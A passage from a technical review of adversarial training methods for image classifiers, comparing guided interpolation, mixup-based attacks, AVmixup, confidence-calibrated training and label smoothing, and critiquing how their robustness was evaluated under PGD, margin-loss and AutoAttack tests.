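In *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) chose which images to mix. They call a training image attackable if PGD makes the current network misclassify it, and guarded if PGD fails. On CIFAR-10, the attackable share fell quickly after they cut the learning rate at epoch 30, and robust test accuracy began to fall too. They think robust accuracy fell because adversarial training ran out of useful examples.

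The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the attackable share is the network's robust error on the training set. When this share and robust test accuracy both fall, the network is showing robust overfitting. The paper's experiments separately address whether a fresh supply of attackable images helps.

During each epoch, the method records the images that PGD fools the network on. In the next epoch, it pairs images from this list at random and averages each pair's images and labels with equal weights, so a blend of a cat and a truck is labeled half cat and half truck. Each batch contains 64 original images and 64 blends, and PGD attacks all of them after the mixing. A blend counts as attackable only if the network's prediction after the attack matches neither of its two classes. About 90% of the blends made from the list were attackable, far more than when images were paired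 at random without it.

Mixup with random weights trains the network to change its output gradually from one class to another, whereas a robust network should give a constant output around each image. Chen and colleagues instead fix the weight at 0.5, arguing that training only on the originals and the midpoints leaves room for a sharp boundary. In their tests, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 47.88% to 53.57% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.42% to 81.59%.

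They compared guided interpolation with plain mixup (random partners and weights, attacked after mixing) only in plots under PGD-20. The guided version was more robust than plain mixup, which in turn beat adversarial training without mixing. The tables, which also cover AutoAttack and a margin-loss attack, use IAT as the mixup baseline. These are the results at the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
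|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 81.72% | 51.05% | 49.86% | 47.25% |
| | IAT | 90.61% | 41.11% | 41.93% | 36.43% |
| | Guided | 81.59% | 53.57% | 50.07% | 47.91% |
| Wide 32-10 | Adversarial | 86.73% | 53.66% | 53.66% | 50.96% |
| | IAT | 95.79% | 50.85% | 49.53% | 11.51% |
| | Guided | 86.49% | 55.92% | 53.99% | 51.92% |

Guided interpolation gained 2.3 to 2.5 points under PGD-20 but only 0.7 to 1.0 under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy fell very slightly. On ResNet-18, the AutoAttack gain was larger at the end of training, at 2.3 points, because plain adversarial training had overfitted more by then.

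The wide IAT network's result is the most alarming, because the network loses almost all of its apparent robustness under AutoAttack. Lamb and colleagues measured about 34% accuracy for their own IAT network under the same attack, so the loss may be due more to this particular retraining than to IAT in general.

Chen and colleagues also added guided interpolation to other training methods. With TRADES on a wide network, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.54% to 53.37% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.92% to 83.64%. With GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, it raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 56.69% to 64.97%, but under AutoAttack, a stronger test, only from 42.26% to 44.84%. With a fast single-step training method on a wide network, it slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack.

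### Attacking through the mixing step

Bunk and colleagues wanted the attack to search the space between images, which they thought IAT and mix-then-attack explored too little. Their attack works as follows:

1. Draw $\lambda$ from $\mathrm{Beta}(0.5,0.5)$ and start $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ at random points within the budget.
2. Form the blend $x_m'=\lambda(x_i+\delta_i)+(1-\lambda)(x_j+\delta_j)$ and measure the KL divergence between the network's prediction and the mixed label.
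3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to both perturbations, by differentiating through the weighted average.
4. Move each perturbation by a fixed step in the direction of its gradient's sign, clip it to the budget, and return to step 2.

After the last step, the network trains on the final blend. The gradient for $\delta_i$ is $\lambda$ times the gradient at the blend, and the gradient for $\delta_j$ is $1-\lambda$ times that gradient. Their signs agree, so both perturbations move in the same direction. With $\lambda$ fixed, this is almost the same as mixing the images before the attack, apart from the random start and some clipping.

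The full method also lets the attacker change $\lambda$. Bunk and colleagues write $\lambda=\kappa+(1-\kappa)\,\sigma(\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ takes values between 0 and 1 and $\kappa=0.65$, so one image always keeps at least 65% of the weight and the blend stays near a real image. PGD updates $\gamma$ along with the perturbations, which enlarges the search. If typical pixel values differ from their average by 0.25, as in the earlier calculations, two images are about 20 apart. Changing $\lambda$ by 0.1 then moves the blend by about 2, which is more than the longest perturbation in the usual budget (1.74).

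In a batch, each image appears in two blends, once as the first image and once as the partner. A simple implementation would use one perturbation for both appearances, which would then have to work in two different blends. The full method gives each appearance its own perturbation.

**The label.** An attack that pushes the cat picture away from the truck picture could leave the mixed label out of step with the image. Bunk and colleagues therefore tried computing the label's weight from the position of the blend:

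$$\lambda_y = 1+\frac{(x_i'-x_m')\cdot v}{v\cdot v}, \qquad v=x_j'-x_i'$$

Here $x_i'$ and $x_j'$ are the perturbed images, and the blend lies exactly on the line between them, with $x_i'-x_m'=-(1-\lambda)v$, so the formula just returns $\lambda$. The formula could make a difference if the attack changed the image's mixing weight while the label would otherwise keep its initial weight, or if the code measured against the clean images. Even measured against the clean images, the weight could shift by less than 0.1 because of the perturbations. The measured effect was tiny, 52.64% compared with 52.69% under AutoAttack. Bunk and colleagues attribute this to high dimensions, where a perturbation rarely lines up with the direction between two images.

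The next table compares all three orders on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. AutoAttack ran in a reduced mode, which gave nearly the same result as the full version on the one network tested with both (48.7% and 48.6%).

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 83.3% | 50.2% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5% | 49.9% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5% | 52.1% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
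| Through mixing, fixed $\lambda$, shared perturbations | 82.3% | 51.5% | 51.1% | 47.6% |
| Through mixing, fixed $\lambda$ | 80.5% | 52.4% | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| Through mixing, learned $\lambda$, shared perturbations | 81.6% | 52.9% | 52.7% | 48.3% |
| Through mixing, learned $\lambda$ | 79.8% | 54.1% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

None of the mixing schemes raised clean accuracy. The full method gained 4.2 points over plain adversarial training under PGD-100 but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and it lost 3.5 points on clean images. Mix-then-attack looks worse, with a gain of 2.1 points under PGD-100, no gain under AutoAttack, and the lowest clean accuracy of all.

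Square Attack mostly found no further adversarial examples after AutoAttack's other three attacks, so gradient masking probably didn't cause these drops. As with IAT, PGD on cross-entropy may instead be a poor test of networks trained on mixed labels.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Mix-then-attack and the version with fixed $\lambda$ and separate perturbations run nearly the same attack, yet they differ by 2.0 points on clean images and 1.1 under AutoAttack. That is almost as large as the full method's advantage over plain adversarial training.

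In the attack-then-mix row, Bunk and colleagues mixed only adversarial images, without IAT's clean half, and clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points instead of rising by four or more as it does with IAT. This counts against the idea that weaker perturbations explain IAT's gain, and suggests that the mixed clean images are important. It isn't conclusive, because $\mathrm{Beta}(0.5,0.5)$ mixes less than IAT's distribution and leaves more of the perturbation intact.

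*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) supports the ranking on clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, mixing adversarial images gave 73.98% accuracy on clean images, while mixing clean images before the attack gave 62.66%. With CutMix, the figures were 72.15% and 62.63%. The paper concludes that mixing clean images gives more robustness but lower clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, Bunk and colleagues reported PGD results but not AutoAttack results. Plain adversarial training scored 24.9% under PGD-100 and 56.7% on clean images, mix-then-attack scored 28.5% and 50.3%, and the full method scored 29.1% and 52.0%. Fixing $\lambda$ did slightly better than learning it, at 29.2% under attack and 53.8% on clean images. The four-point improvement under PGD is probably an overestimate, because much of the gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared under AutoAttack.

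With a larger network, both the gain in robust accuracy and the loss in clean accuracy were smaller. On CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer wide network, the full method raised robust accuracy under the standard version of AutoAttack from 51.99% to 52.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.20% to 85.11%.

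## Adversarial vertex mixup

Adversarial vertex mixup (AVmixup) trains on points along the line from an image through its adversarial example, and lowers the target confidence as the points get farther from the image. Lee and colleagues reported that it raised both clean and robust accuracy on four datasets. Other groups have also measured higher clean accuracy. The gain in robustness depends heavily on the attack, and on CIFAR-100 it almost disappears when the attack uses a margin loss.

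### Adversarial feature overfitting

Lee and colleagues attribute the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images to adversarial feature overfitting, which they define in a model with two classes. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each example has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_A^2),\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\sigma_B^2)$$

The first feature is robust, because its average equals the label and its spread $\sigma_A$ is small. The other $d$ features are non-robust, because their averages shift only slightly towards the label ($\eta$ is small) and their spread $\sigma_B$ is much larger.

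Lee and colleagues then assume that the training set is too small to represent every feature correctly. In the training data, $c$ of the non-robust features look exactly like the robust one, with average $y$ and spread $\sigma_A$. They call these features "insufficient" and the other $d-c$ non-robust features "sufficient". The names refer to the amount of data, not to how useful the features are.

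The classifier is a weighted sum of the features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Lee and colleagues use the variance of this sum to judge how well robustness carries over to new data. In the training data, the sufficient features are the only noisy ones, so the lowest variance comes from giving them almost no weight. In the true distribution, the insufficient features are just as noisy, and spreading the weight more widely averages out some of the noise. The best weight for each sufficient feature is then

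$$w_B=\frac{c}{cd+2c+1}$$

When $d=3$ and $c=1$, $x_2$ is insufficient and $x_3$ and $x_4$ are sufficient. The sample optimum has weights of ½, ½, 0 and 0, which give a true variance of about $\sigma_B^2/4$. The true optimum has weights of ⅓, ⅓, ⅙ and ⅙ and a variance of about $\sigma_B^2/6$. Putting all the weight on $x_1$ would be better still, but nothing in the training data distinguishes $x_1$ from $x_2$, so the theorem gives them equal weights.

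Adversarial training pushes the weights of the sufficient features towards zero if the attack can change each feature by more than $\eta$. According to this account, the weights first approach the true optimum and then overshoot it, which makes the classifier less robust on new data.

The argument's weak point is that it uses variance in place of error, although changing the weights also changes the average score. Suppose $\eta=0.1$, $\sigma_B=1$, and the attack can change every feature by 0.2. With the sample-optimal weights, the attack lowers the average score from 0.55 to 0.35, still on the correct side. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the robust error is about 24%. With the variance-optimal weights, the attack lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.20. The standard deviation is 0.41, so the robust error is about 31%, which is higher than that of the supposedly overfitted sample-optimal classifier.

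If the attack can change each feature by more than $\eta$, adversarial training gives the sufficient features zero weight, and this is also the better choice for robustness. Under such an attack, a sufficient feature points to the wrong class on average and also adds noise, so any classifier in this model that is right more than half the time under attack would become more robust by dropping it. Lee and colleagues support their use of variance with a simpler Gaussian model, but in that model only the noise changes and the class averages stay fixed.

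There is also little evidence that this model applies to deep networks. Lee and colleagues argue that deep networks combine features in intertwined ways and so probably have the same problem, but they did not measure the weight of any feature in a trained network. Their main evidence is a training curve. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under PGD-10 begins to fall after about 40,000 of 80,000 steps, while with AVmixup it keeps rising. However, they also cut the learning rate at step 40,000, and Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting begin soon after the first cut too, so the curve shows that overfitting happens but does not identify its cause.

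Lee and colleagues propose soft labels because a less extreme target should stop training from reducing useful weights to zero. This motivation is reasonable, but none of the theorems involves soft labels, so the support for AVmixup comes from its experiments.

### The vertex and its labels

AVmixup begins with an ordinary PGD attack, which finds a perturbation $\delta$ for the image $x$. The adversarial vertex lies in the same direction but $\gamma$ times as far away:

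$$x_{\text{av}} = x+\gamma\delta$$

The method then draws $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and trains on one point between the image and the vertex:

$$\hat x=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)x_{\text{av}},\qquad \hat y=\alpha\,\phi(y,\lambda_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2)$$

The function $\phi(y,\lambda)$ smooths the label $y$, giving the true class a probability of $\lambda$. The label is $\phi(y,\lambda_1)$ at the image, $\phi(y,\lambda_2)$ at the vertex, and a weighted average of the two in between.

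For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used $\gamma=2$, $\lambda_1=1.0$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$. The table follows a pixel that PGD changed by the full 8 levels.

| $1-\alpha$ | Input | Change to the pixel | Target for the true class | Target for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x$ | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | $x+0.5\delta$ | 4 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | $x+\delta$ | 8 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| 0.75 | $x+1.5\delta$ | 12 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
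| 1 | $x+2\delta$ | 16 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Halfway to the vertex, the input is the adversarial example, and the true class has a target of 0.55. The true class has the highest target until the vertex, where the label is uniform.

Training therefore uses perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the budget of the test attack, and half of them are larger than $\delta$. AVmixup varies the strength of the perturbation but keeps its mean at $\delta$, as in plain adversarial training. The points beyond $\delta$ are not worst cases for a budget of 16/255, because PGD did not search that far. The method needs only one PGD run per image, so it adds almost no compute.

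With $\lambda_2=0.1$, the label at the vertex is uniform only when there are ten classes. Lee and colleagues kept the same parameters for CIFAR-100, where the true class gets 0.1 and each of the other 99 classes gets about 0.009, so the label clearly favors the true class even at the farthest training point.

### Accuracy under PGD and under a margin loss

Lee and colleagues compared networks trained with AVmixup to networks trained on PGD examples with hard labels. They used a wide 34-layer network for both CIFAR datasets, a smaller wide network for SVHN, and PreActResNet18 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64 images. CW-20 is 20-step PGD using the Carlini–Wagner margin loss.

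| Data | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.88% | 62.68% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| | AVmixup | 93.24% | 78.25% | 58.23% | 53.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 61.29% | 46.04% | 25.17% | 22.98% |
| | AVmixup | 74.81% | 62.76% | 38.49% | 23.46% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 92.40% | 75.31% | 58.22% | – |
| | AVmixup | 95.59% | 81.83% | 61.90% | – |
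| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 41.67% | 20.30% | 13.14% | – |
| | AVmixup | 54.27% | 35.46% | 20.31% | – |

On CIFAR-10, AVmixup raised accuracy by 6.4 points on clean images and 11.9 under PGD-20, but only 6.3 under CW-20. Label smoothing alone raised clean accuracy by less than a point, so it can't account for the clean gain. On CIFAR-100, AVmixup gained 13.3 points under PGD-20 but only 0.5 under CW-20, so the PGD-20 result alone suggests too large an improvement in robustness. The CIFAR-100 result is still good if it holds, because clean accuracy rose by 13.5 points with no apparent loss of robustness.

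The number of attack steps also affects AVmixup more than the baseline. On CIFAR-10, increasing PGD from 10 to 20 steps lowered AVmixup's accuracy by 4.4 points and the baseline's by 1.4, so a longer run may find adversarial examples that PGD-20 missed.

Lee and colleagues noticed the weak result under CW-20 and warned that AVmixup "may not be able to withstand other types of attacks". They think training on interpolated points makes a network fit the training perturbations closely and generalise less well to others. To support this, they trained networks on images with Gaussian noise. The network trained with mixup scored 94.85% on noisy test images and 92.56% on clean ones, compared with 92.96% and 92.77% without mixup. Mixup made the network more specialised to the kind of input it was trained on, though random noise is a loose analogy for an attack.

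The soft labels suggest another explanation for the gap between the PGD and CW columns, though it is a conjecture. Along $\delta$, the training target for the true class falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.55 at the edge of the budget, which creates a slope in the loss without changing the correct answer. PGD on cross-entropy follows the local slope, so it may end at an image that the network still classifies correctly. Any perturbation that causes a mistake has a higher loss, at least 0.69 compared with 0.60 for a probability of 0.55, but PGD will miss it if the slope leads elsewhere. A margin loss is less prone to this problem.

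Lee and colleagues ran transfer attacks to check for gradient masking. AVmixup had 68.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against examples made on the adversarially trained network, well above its 58.23% under PGD-20 on its own gradients. They took this as confirmation that the robustness is real. As with IAT, however, a model can pass this test even if its measured robustness is a fairly large overestimate.

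They also added AVmixup to the official code for TRADES. The resulting network scored 90.36% on clean images and 58.27% under PGD-20, compared with 84.92% and 56.61% for the more robust of two TRADES networks. This comparison doesn't include a margin-loss attack.

### How much the labels matter

AVmixup has three parameters, and Lee and colleagues say that finding good values takes a line search or an exhaustive search. Their appendix gives CIFAR-10 results for several combinations of values. The table adds the true-class target at the adversarial example $x+\delta$, calculated from the definition.

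| $\lambda_1$ / $\lambda_2$ | Target at $x+\delta$, $\gamma=1$ | PGD-10, $\gamma=1$ | Target at $x+\delta$, $\gamma=2$ | PGD-10, $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0.1 | 0.10 | 7.43% | 0.55 | 53.19% |
| 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.10 | 14.07% | 0.30 | 51.43% |
| 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 42.49% | 0.75 | 49.33% |
| 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.70 | 47.36% | 0.60 | 53.06% |

The calculated targets explain the collapse in the first two rows. With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$, the vertex is the adversarial example itself and its label is uniform, so the network learns to assign equal probability to every class where the test attack ends up. With $\gamma=2$, the uniform label moves outside the budget, and the target at the adversarial example again gives the most weight to the true class.

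With $\gamma=2$ and labels of 1.0 and 0.1, the network in the appendix's ablation scored 53.19% under PGD-10, but the main results list 62.67% for the same three values. Lee and colleagues do not explain the 9.5-point difference, which is almost as large as AVmixup's gain under PGD-20.

Lee et al. combined AVmixup with feature scattering because they believed that AVmixup needs varied adversarial examples. Feature scattering is an earlier method that perturbs a whole batch together, taking into account the relationships between its images. On CIFAR-10, feature scattering alone reached 69.74% accuracy under PGD-20 and 60.77% under CW-20 in their reproduction. The combination reached 82.31% and 71.88%, with 92.37% on clean images. Running the attacks for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the combination's robust accuracy by less than three points.

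These numbers probably overstate true robustness. The best CutMix network of Rebuffi and colleagues, with 70 layers, reached 60.07% under a stronger set of attacks. On SVHN, the accuracy of feature scattering alone fell from 58.67% under PGD-20 to 38.89% under the longer CW-100 attack.

The combination is also very sensitive to its labels, as these CIFAR-10 results with $\gamma=1$ show:

| $\lambda_1$ / $\lambda_2$ | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
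|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.5 | 91.94% | 74.43% | 62.87% |
| 0.5 / 0.3 | 92.82% | 57.67% | 55.18% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 92.25% | 71.55% | 63.01% |
| 0.5 / 0.7 | 92.37% | 82.31% | 71.88% |
| 0.5 / 1.0 | 92.11% | 78.70% | 62.96% |
| 1.0 / 0.5 | 93.07% | 53.42% | 56.72% |

Clean accuracy varies by about one point and PGD-20 accuracy by 29 points. The best row has a target of 0.5 at the clean image and 0.7 at the vertex, so the network learns to be *more* confident as the perturbation grows. This reverses the idea behind the original settings. It could also make PGD less effective, since the attack moves toward lower confidence in the true class and training has raised that confidence along the perturbation. On CIFAR-100, with a similar pattern of labels, accuracy was slightly higher under FGSM (78.92%) than on clean images (78.62%). Lee and colleagues attribute this to AVmixup rather than label leaking.

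### Tests by other groups

Three other groups measured AVmixup as a baseline. *Regional Adversarial Training for Better Robust Generalization* (Song, Fan and colleagues, 2021) tested it under PGD, a margin loss and an attack that only queries the network. *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training* (Adachi, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2023) reimplemented it and reported results from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-20. *AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) attacked it with Foolbox, a public attack library, using PGD steps of 1/255, while the others used 2/255.

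All of them used a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255:

| Test | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, PGD | AVmixup, clean | AVmixup, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, PGD-20 | 86.88% | 46.34% | 93.24% | 58.23% |
| Song and colleagues, PGD-10 | 86.92% | 47.74% | 92.40% | 62.19% |
| Adachi and colleagues, PGD-20 | 85.83% | 50.80% | 94.81% | 65.01% |
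| Hwang and colleagues, Foolbox PGD | 88.72% | 51.64% | 90.46% | 46.44% |

AVmixup had the higher clean accuracy in every comparison, but in the last row it was 5.2 points less robust than adversarial training. A TRADES network in the same test reached 55.32%. The smaller steps may have made the attack stronger against AVmixup, but the networks also differ, so the attack may not explain the whole reversal.

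The original CIFAR-100 result looks like an outlier. Lee and colleagues reported 38.49% under PGD-20. Adachi and colleagues adapted the official CIFAR-10 code to CIFAR-100 and got 27.05%, and they say they could not match the earlier figure. Hwang and colleagues measured 27.35%, only 1.9 points above adversarial training. Song and colleagues measured 29.53% with the weaker PGD-10, but under the margin loss AVmixup scored 24.00% and adversarial training 23.95%. Clean accuracy rose by about ten points in both Song's and Hwang's tests. The most consistent finding for CIFAR-100 is a large gain in clean accuracy with little or no gain in robustness.

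Results on larger images were mixed. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, Song and colleagues found AVmixup 4.4 points better than adversarial training on clean images, but 3.4 points worse under PGD-10 and 7.7 points worse under the margin loss. On Tiny ImageNet, Hwang and colleagues found AVmixup better both on clean images (65.09% versus 58.44%) and under the strongest of their attacks (26.52% versus 20.79%).

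The query attack in Song and colleagues' tests is a useful check for gradient masking because it does not need the network's gradients. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it reduced AVmixup's accuracy to 58.00%, below the 62.19% measured under PGD-10 on the full test set. An attack that does not use gradients should not be stronger than one that does, so PGD-10 probably overestimated AVmixup's robustness. The margin-loss attack was slightly stronger than the query attack, reducing accuracy to 56.83%, which suggests that the gradients were usable and the cross-entropy loss was the problem. Under the margin-loss attack, AVmixup was still about 8 points more accurate than adversarial training.

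Adachi and colleagues tested a version of AVmixup with $\gamma=1$ and randomly drawn amounts of smoothing, an ablation that helps separate the effect of the interpolation from that of the labels.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, hard labels | 85.83% | 50.80% |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 86.33% | 54.78% |
| Interpolated, hard labels | 89.60% | 44.70% |
| Interpolated, smoothed labels | 93.97% | 60.96% |

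Like training against a milder attack, interpolation with hard labels raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness. Smoothing the labels reverses the loss of robustness under PGD and raises clean accuracy further. AVmixup's apparent escape from this trade-off therefore depends on its labels, which could also mislead PGD. Adachi and colleagues' own extension, which perturbs different regions of an image by different amounts, has the same weakness in a more extreme form, with 80.66% accuracy under PGD-20 but 56.90% under CW-20.

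They also varied the test budget. AVmixup's accuracy dropped sharply once the attack could change pixels by more than 8 levels, even though its training images included changes of up to 16. This is likely because the labels give the true class only a small advantage for changes that large.

No one appears to have published an AutoAttack result for an AVmixup network or an attack designed specifically for one. Bunk and colleagues ran AutoAttack on several other mixing schemes but did not test AVmixup, which they criticise for ignoring the space between different images. AVmixup's robust accuracies therefore all come from weaker evaluations than those that exposed IAT's weakness.

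### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, also lower the target confidence with distance, but they let the classifier refuse to answer. For a perturbation $\delta$ and $K$ classes, their training label is

$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,y+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\tfrac1K,\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

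where $y$ is the one-hot label and $\rho$ controls how fast the confidence falls. The label is uniform at the edge of the budget, where AVmixup's CIFAR-10 settings still give the true class 0.55. It also gets there much sooner. With $\rho=10$ and ten classes, a perturbation of a tenth of the budget already lowers the true-class target to 0.41, and one of half the budget lowers it to 0.10. AVmixup's targets at the same two distances are 0.955 and 0.775.

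A uniform label at the edge of the perturbation budget is a bad choice for a classifier that must label every image, as AVmixup's 7.43% with $\gamma=1$ shows. Stutz and colleagues avoid the problem by rejecting any image whose highest class probability is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the clean images it would classify correctly. An attack then succeeds only if the network assigns the wrong class with a probability that meets the threshold.

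This changes what the attacker should look for. Standard PGD lowers the probability of the true class and may produce an uncertain image, which the classifier rejects. Stutz and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of the most likely wrong class, both in training and in testing:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{k\ne y}\ p_k(x+\delta)$$

Half of each training batch consists of clean images with hard labels, which trains the network to stay confident on ordinary images. The evaluation used seven attacks for each type of perturbation, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 iterations, and counted the worst result for each image. It is far more demanding than any evaluation AVmixup has received, and it targets the defence directly.

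They also give an example in which lower confidence helps clean accuracy. Two points lie exactly $\epsilon$ apart, have different labels, and each occur with probability ½. Adversarial training moves each point onto the other and trains the model to predict both labels at both locations, so its clean error is 50%. Adding an equal number of clean examples does not reduce this error. If the perturbed points are given a uniform label, only the clean examples favour a class, and the clean error is zero.

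The example establishes only accuracy, though Stutz and colleagues describe this as achieving accuracy and robustness together. The attacker can still move one point exactly onto the other. The classifier then receives an input identical to a genuine one, so it can't reject the attacked point without rejecting the genuine one.

On image data, they report better clean accuracy than adversarial training, and greater robustness to larger perturbations and to kinds of perturbation not used in training. These robustness results count a rejected adversarial image as a success for the defence, so they are not comparable with AVmixup's robust accuracy or with AutoAttack scores, which count only correctly classified images. Rejection is useful in a system that can pass uncertain images to a person, but in a system that must always act, an attacker can still do harm by making the classifier reject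 images it would otherwise get right.

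## Label smoothing on clean and adversarial examples

AVmixup softens an image's label more as the perturbation grows, whereas ordinary label smoothing softens every label by the same amount. Researchers have tried ordinary smoothing within adversarial training, and also as a replacement for it that needs less compute because it uses no adversarial examples. As a replacement, it mostly protects against weak attacks. Within adversarial training, it adds less than one percentage point of robust accuracy under AutoAttack and hardly changes clean accuracy.

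### The score gap behind a smoothed label

With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\alpha$, the smoothed label is

$$y^{\text{LS}}_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the true class gets $0.9+0.01=0.91$ and each wrong class gets 0.01. Some papers give the true-class target instead of $\alpha$. A target of 0.9 with ten classes corresponds to $\alpha\approx0.11$.

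The network turns its class scores, also called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The ratio of two probabilities therefore depends only on the gap between their scores. If $t$ is the true class and $i$ a wrong one, $p_t/p_i = e^{z_t-z_i}$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities equal the targets, so the best gap is

$$m = \log\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \log\Big(1+\frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

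With label smoothing at $\alpha=0.1$ and ten classes, cross-entropy is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\log 91\approx4.5$. With a hard label, the target probability for the wrong classes is zero, so no finite gap minimizes the loss.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write the smoothed loss in terms of the gaps $M_i=z_t-z_i$:

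$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne t}e^{-M_i}\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\neq t} M_i$$

The logarithm is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the gaps widen. The last term is a penalty that rises with them, and the two balance at $M_i=m$. They also measured the approximate range of scores in trained CIFAR-10 networks. The widths of those ranges come very close to the calculated gaps:

| $\alpha$ | Target for the true class | Target for each wrong class | Calculated gap | Measured width of the score range |
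|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | No limit | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

### Why a small gap can mislead an attack

Dividing all scores by 20 doesn't change any predicted class, but it can change which perturbation has the highest cross-entropy. Suppose a smoothed network scores the correct class of a clean image 0.75 above each of nine wrong classes. Perturbation A narrows all nine gaps to 0.25. Perturbation B leaves eight gaps unchanged and reduces the ninth to −0.1, which changes the predicted class.

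| Perturbation | Smallest gap | Wrong prediction? | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with all scores multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | No | 2.08 | 0.06 |
| B | −0.1 | Yes | 1.77 | 2.13 |

PGD on cross-entropy selects the harmless perturbation A on the smoothed network, but selects B once the scores are scaled up. When the gaps between the correct class's score and the others are small, the nine wrong classes have similar probabilities, so all their gaps affect cross-entropy about equally. When the gaps are large, the closest wrong class dominates the loss. A margin loss depends only on the smallest gap, so PGD on that loss selects B at either scale. Very large scores cause a different failure, described earlier, in which the gradient rounds to zero.

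Flat regions in the scores may also weaken PGD. Smoothing penalises any gap wider than $m$, so a network could learn scores that level off around each training image. In a flat region, the sign of the gradient gives little information about where the nearest decision boundary lies, and an attack with small steps may never leave the region. Switching to a margin loss would not help much there, but larger steps or a different starting point might.

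A small score gap doesn't give robustness by itself. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimate the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes class $y$ to class $k$, treating the network as linear:

$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

The numerator is the score gap, and the denominator is how much the gap can shrink when every pixel moves by one level. If the gap is 15 and can shrink by 3 per level, the attack needs 5 levels. Dividing all scores by 20 gives $0.75/0.15$, so the attack still needs 5 levels. Smoothing can therefore help only if it reduces the gradients by a larger factor than the gap, or aligns the gradients of different classes so that an attack can't lower one score without lowering the others.

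Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks gradients more than it shrinks the score gap. On MNIST, label smoothing alone shrank both, and the smaller gap cancelled the benefit of the smaller gradients. They proposed adding random noise to the training images so that smoothing would imitate adversarial training more closely.

### Smoothing in place of adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) compared several ways to distribute the probability that smoothing takes from the true class. Standard smoothing divides it equally among the wrong classes. Their "adversarial" smoothing gives all of it to the wrong class with the lowest score, and "second-best" smoothing gives it all to the one with the highest. Boltzmann smoothing lies between the standard and adversarial methods. Goibert and Dohmatob prove that each method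 amounts to ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the score gap between the true class and whichever classes receive the probability.

They attacked the networks with FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner had no fixed budget. These are the accuracies on SVHN with LeNet, a small convolutional network. The BIM budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.2 is 51/255.

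| Training | Clean | BIM, budget 0.05 | BIM, budget 0.2 | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
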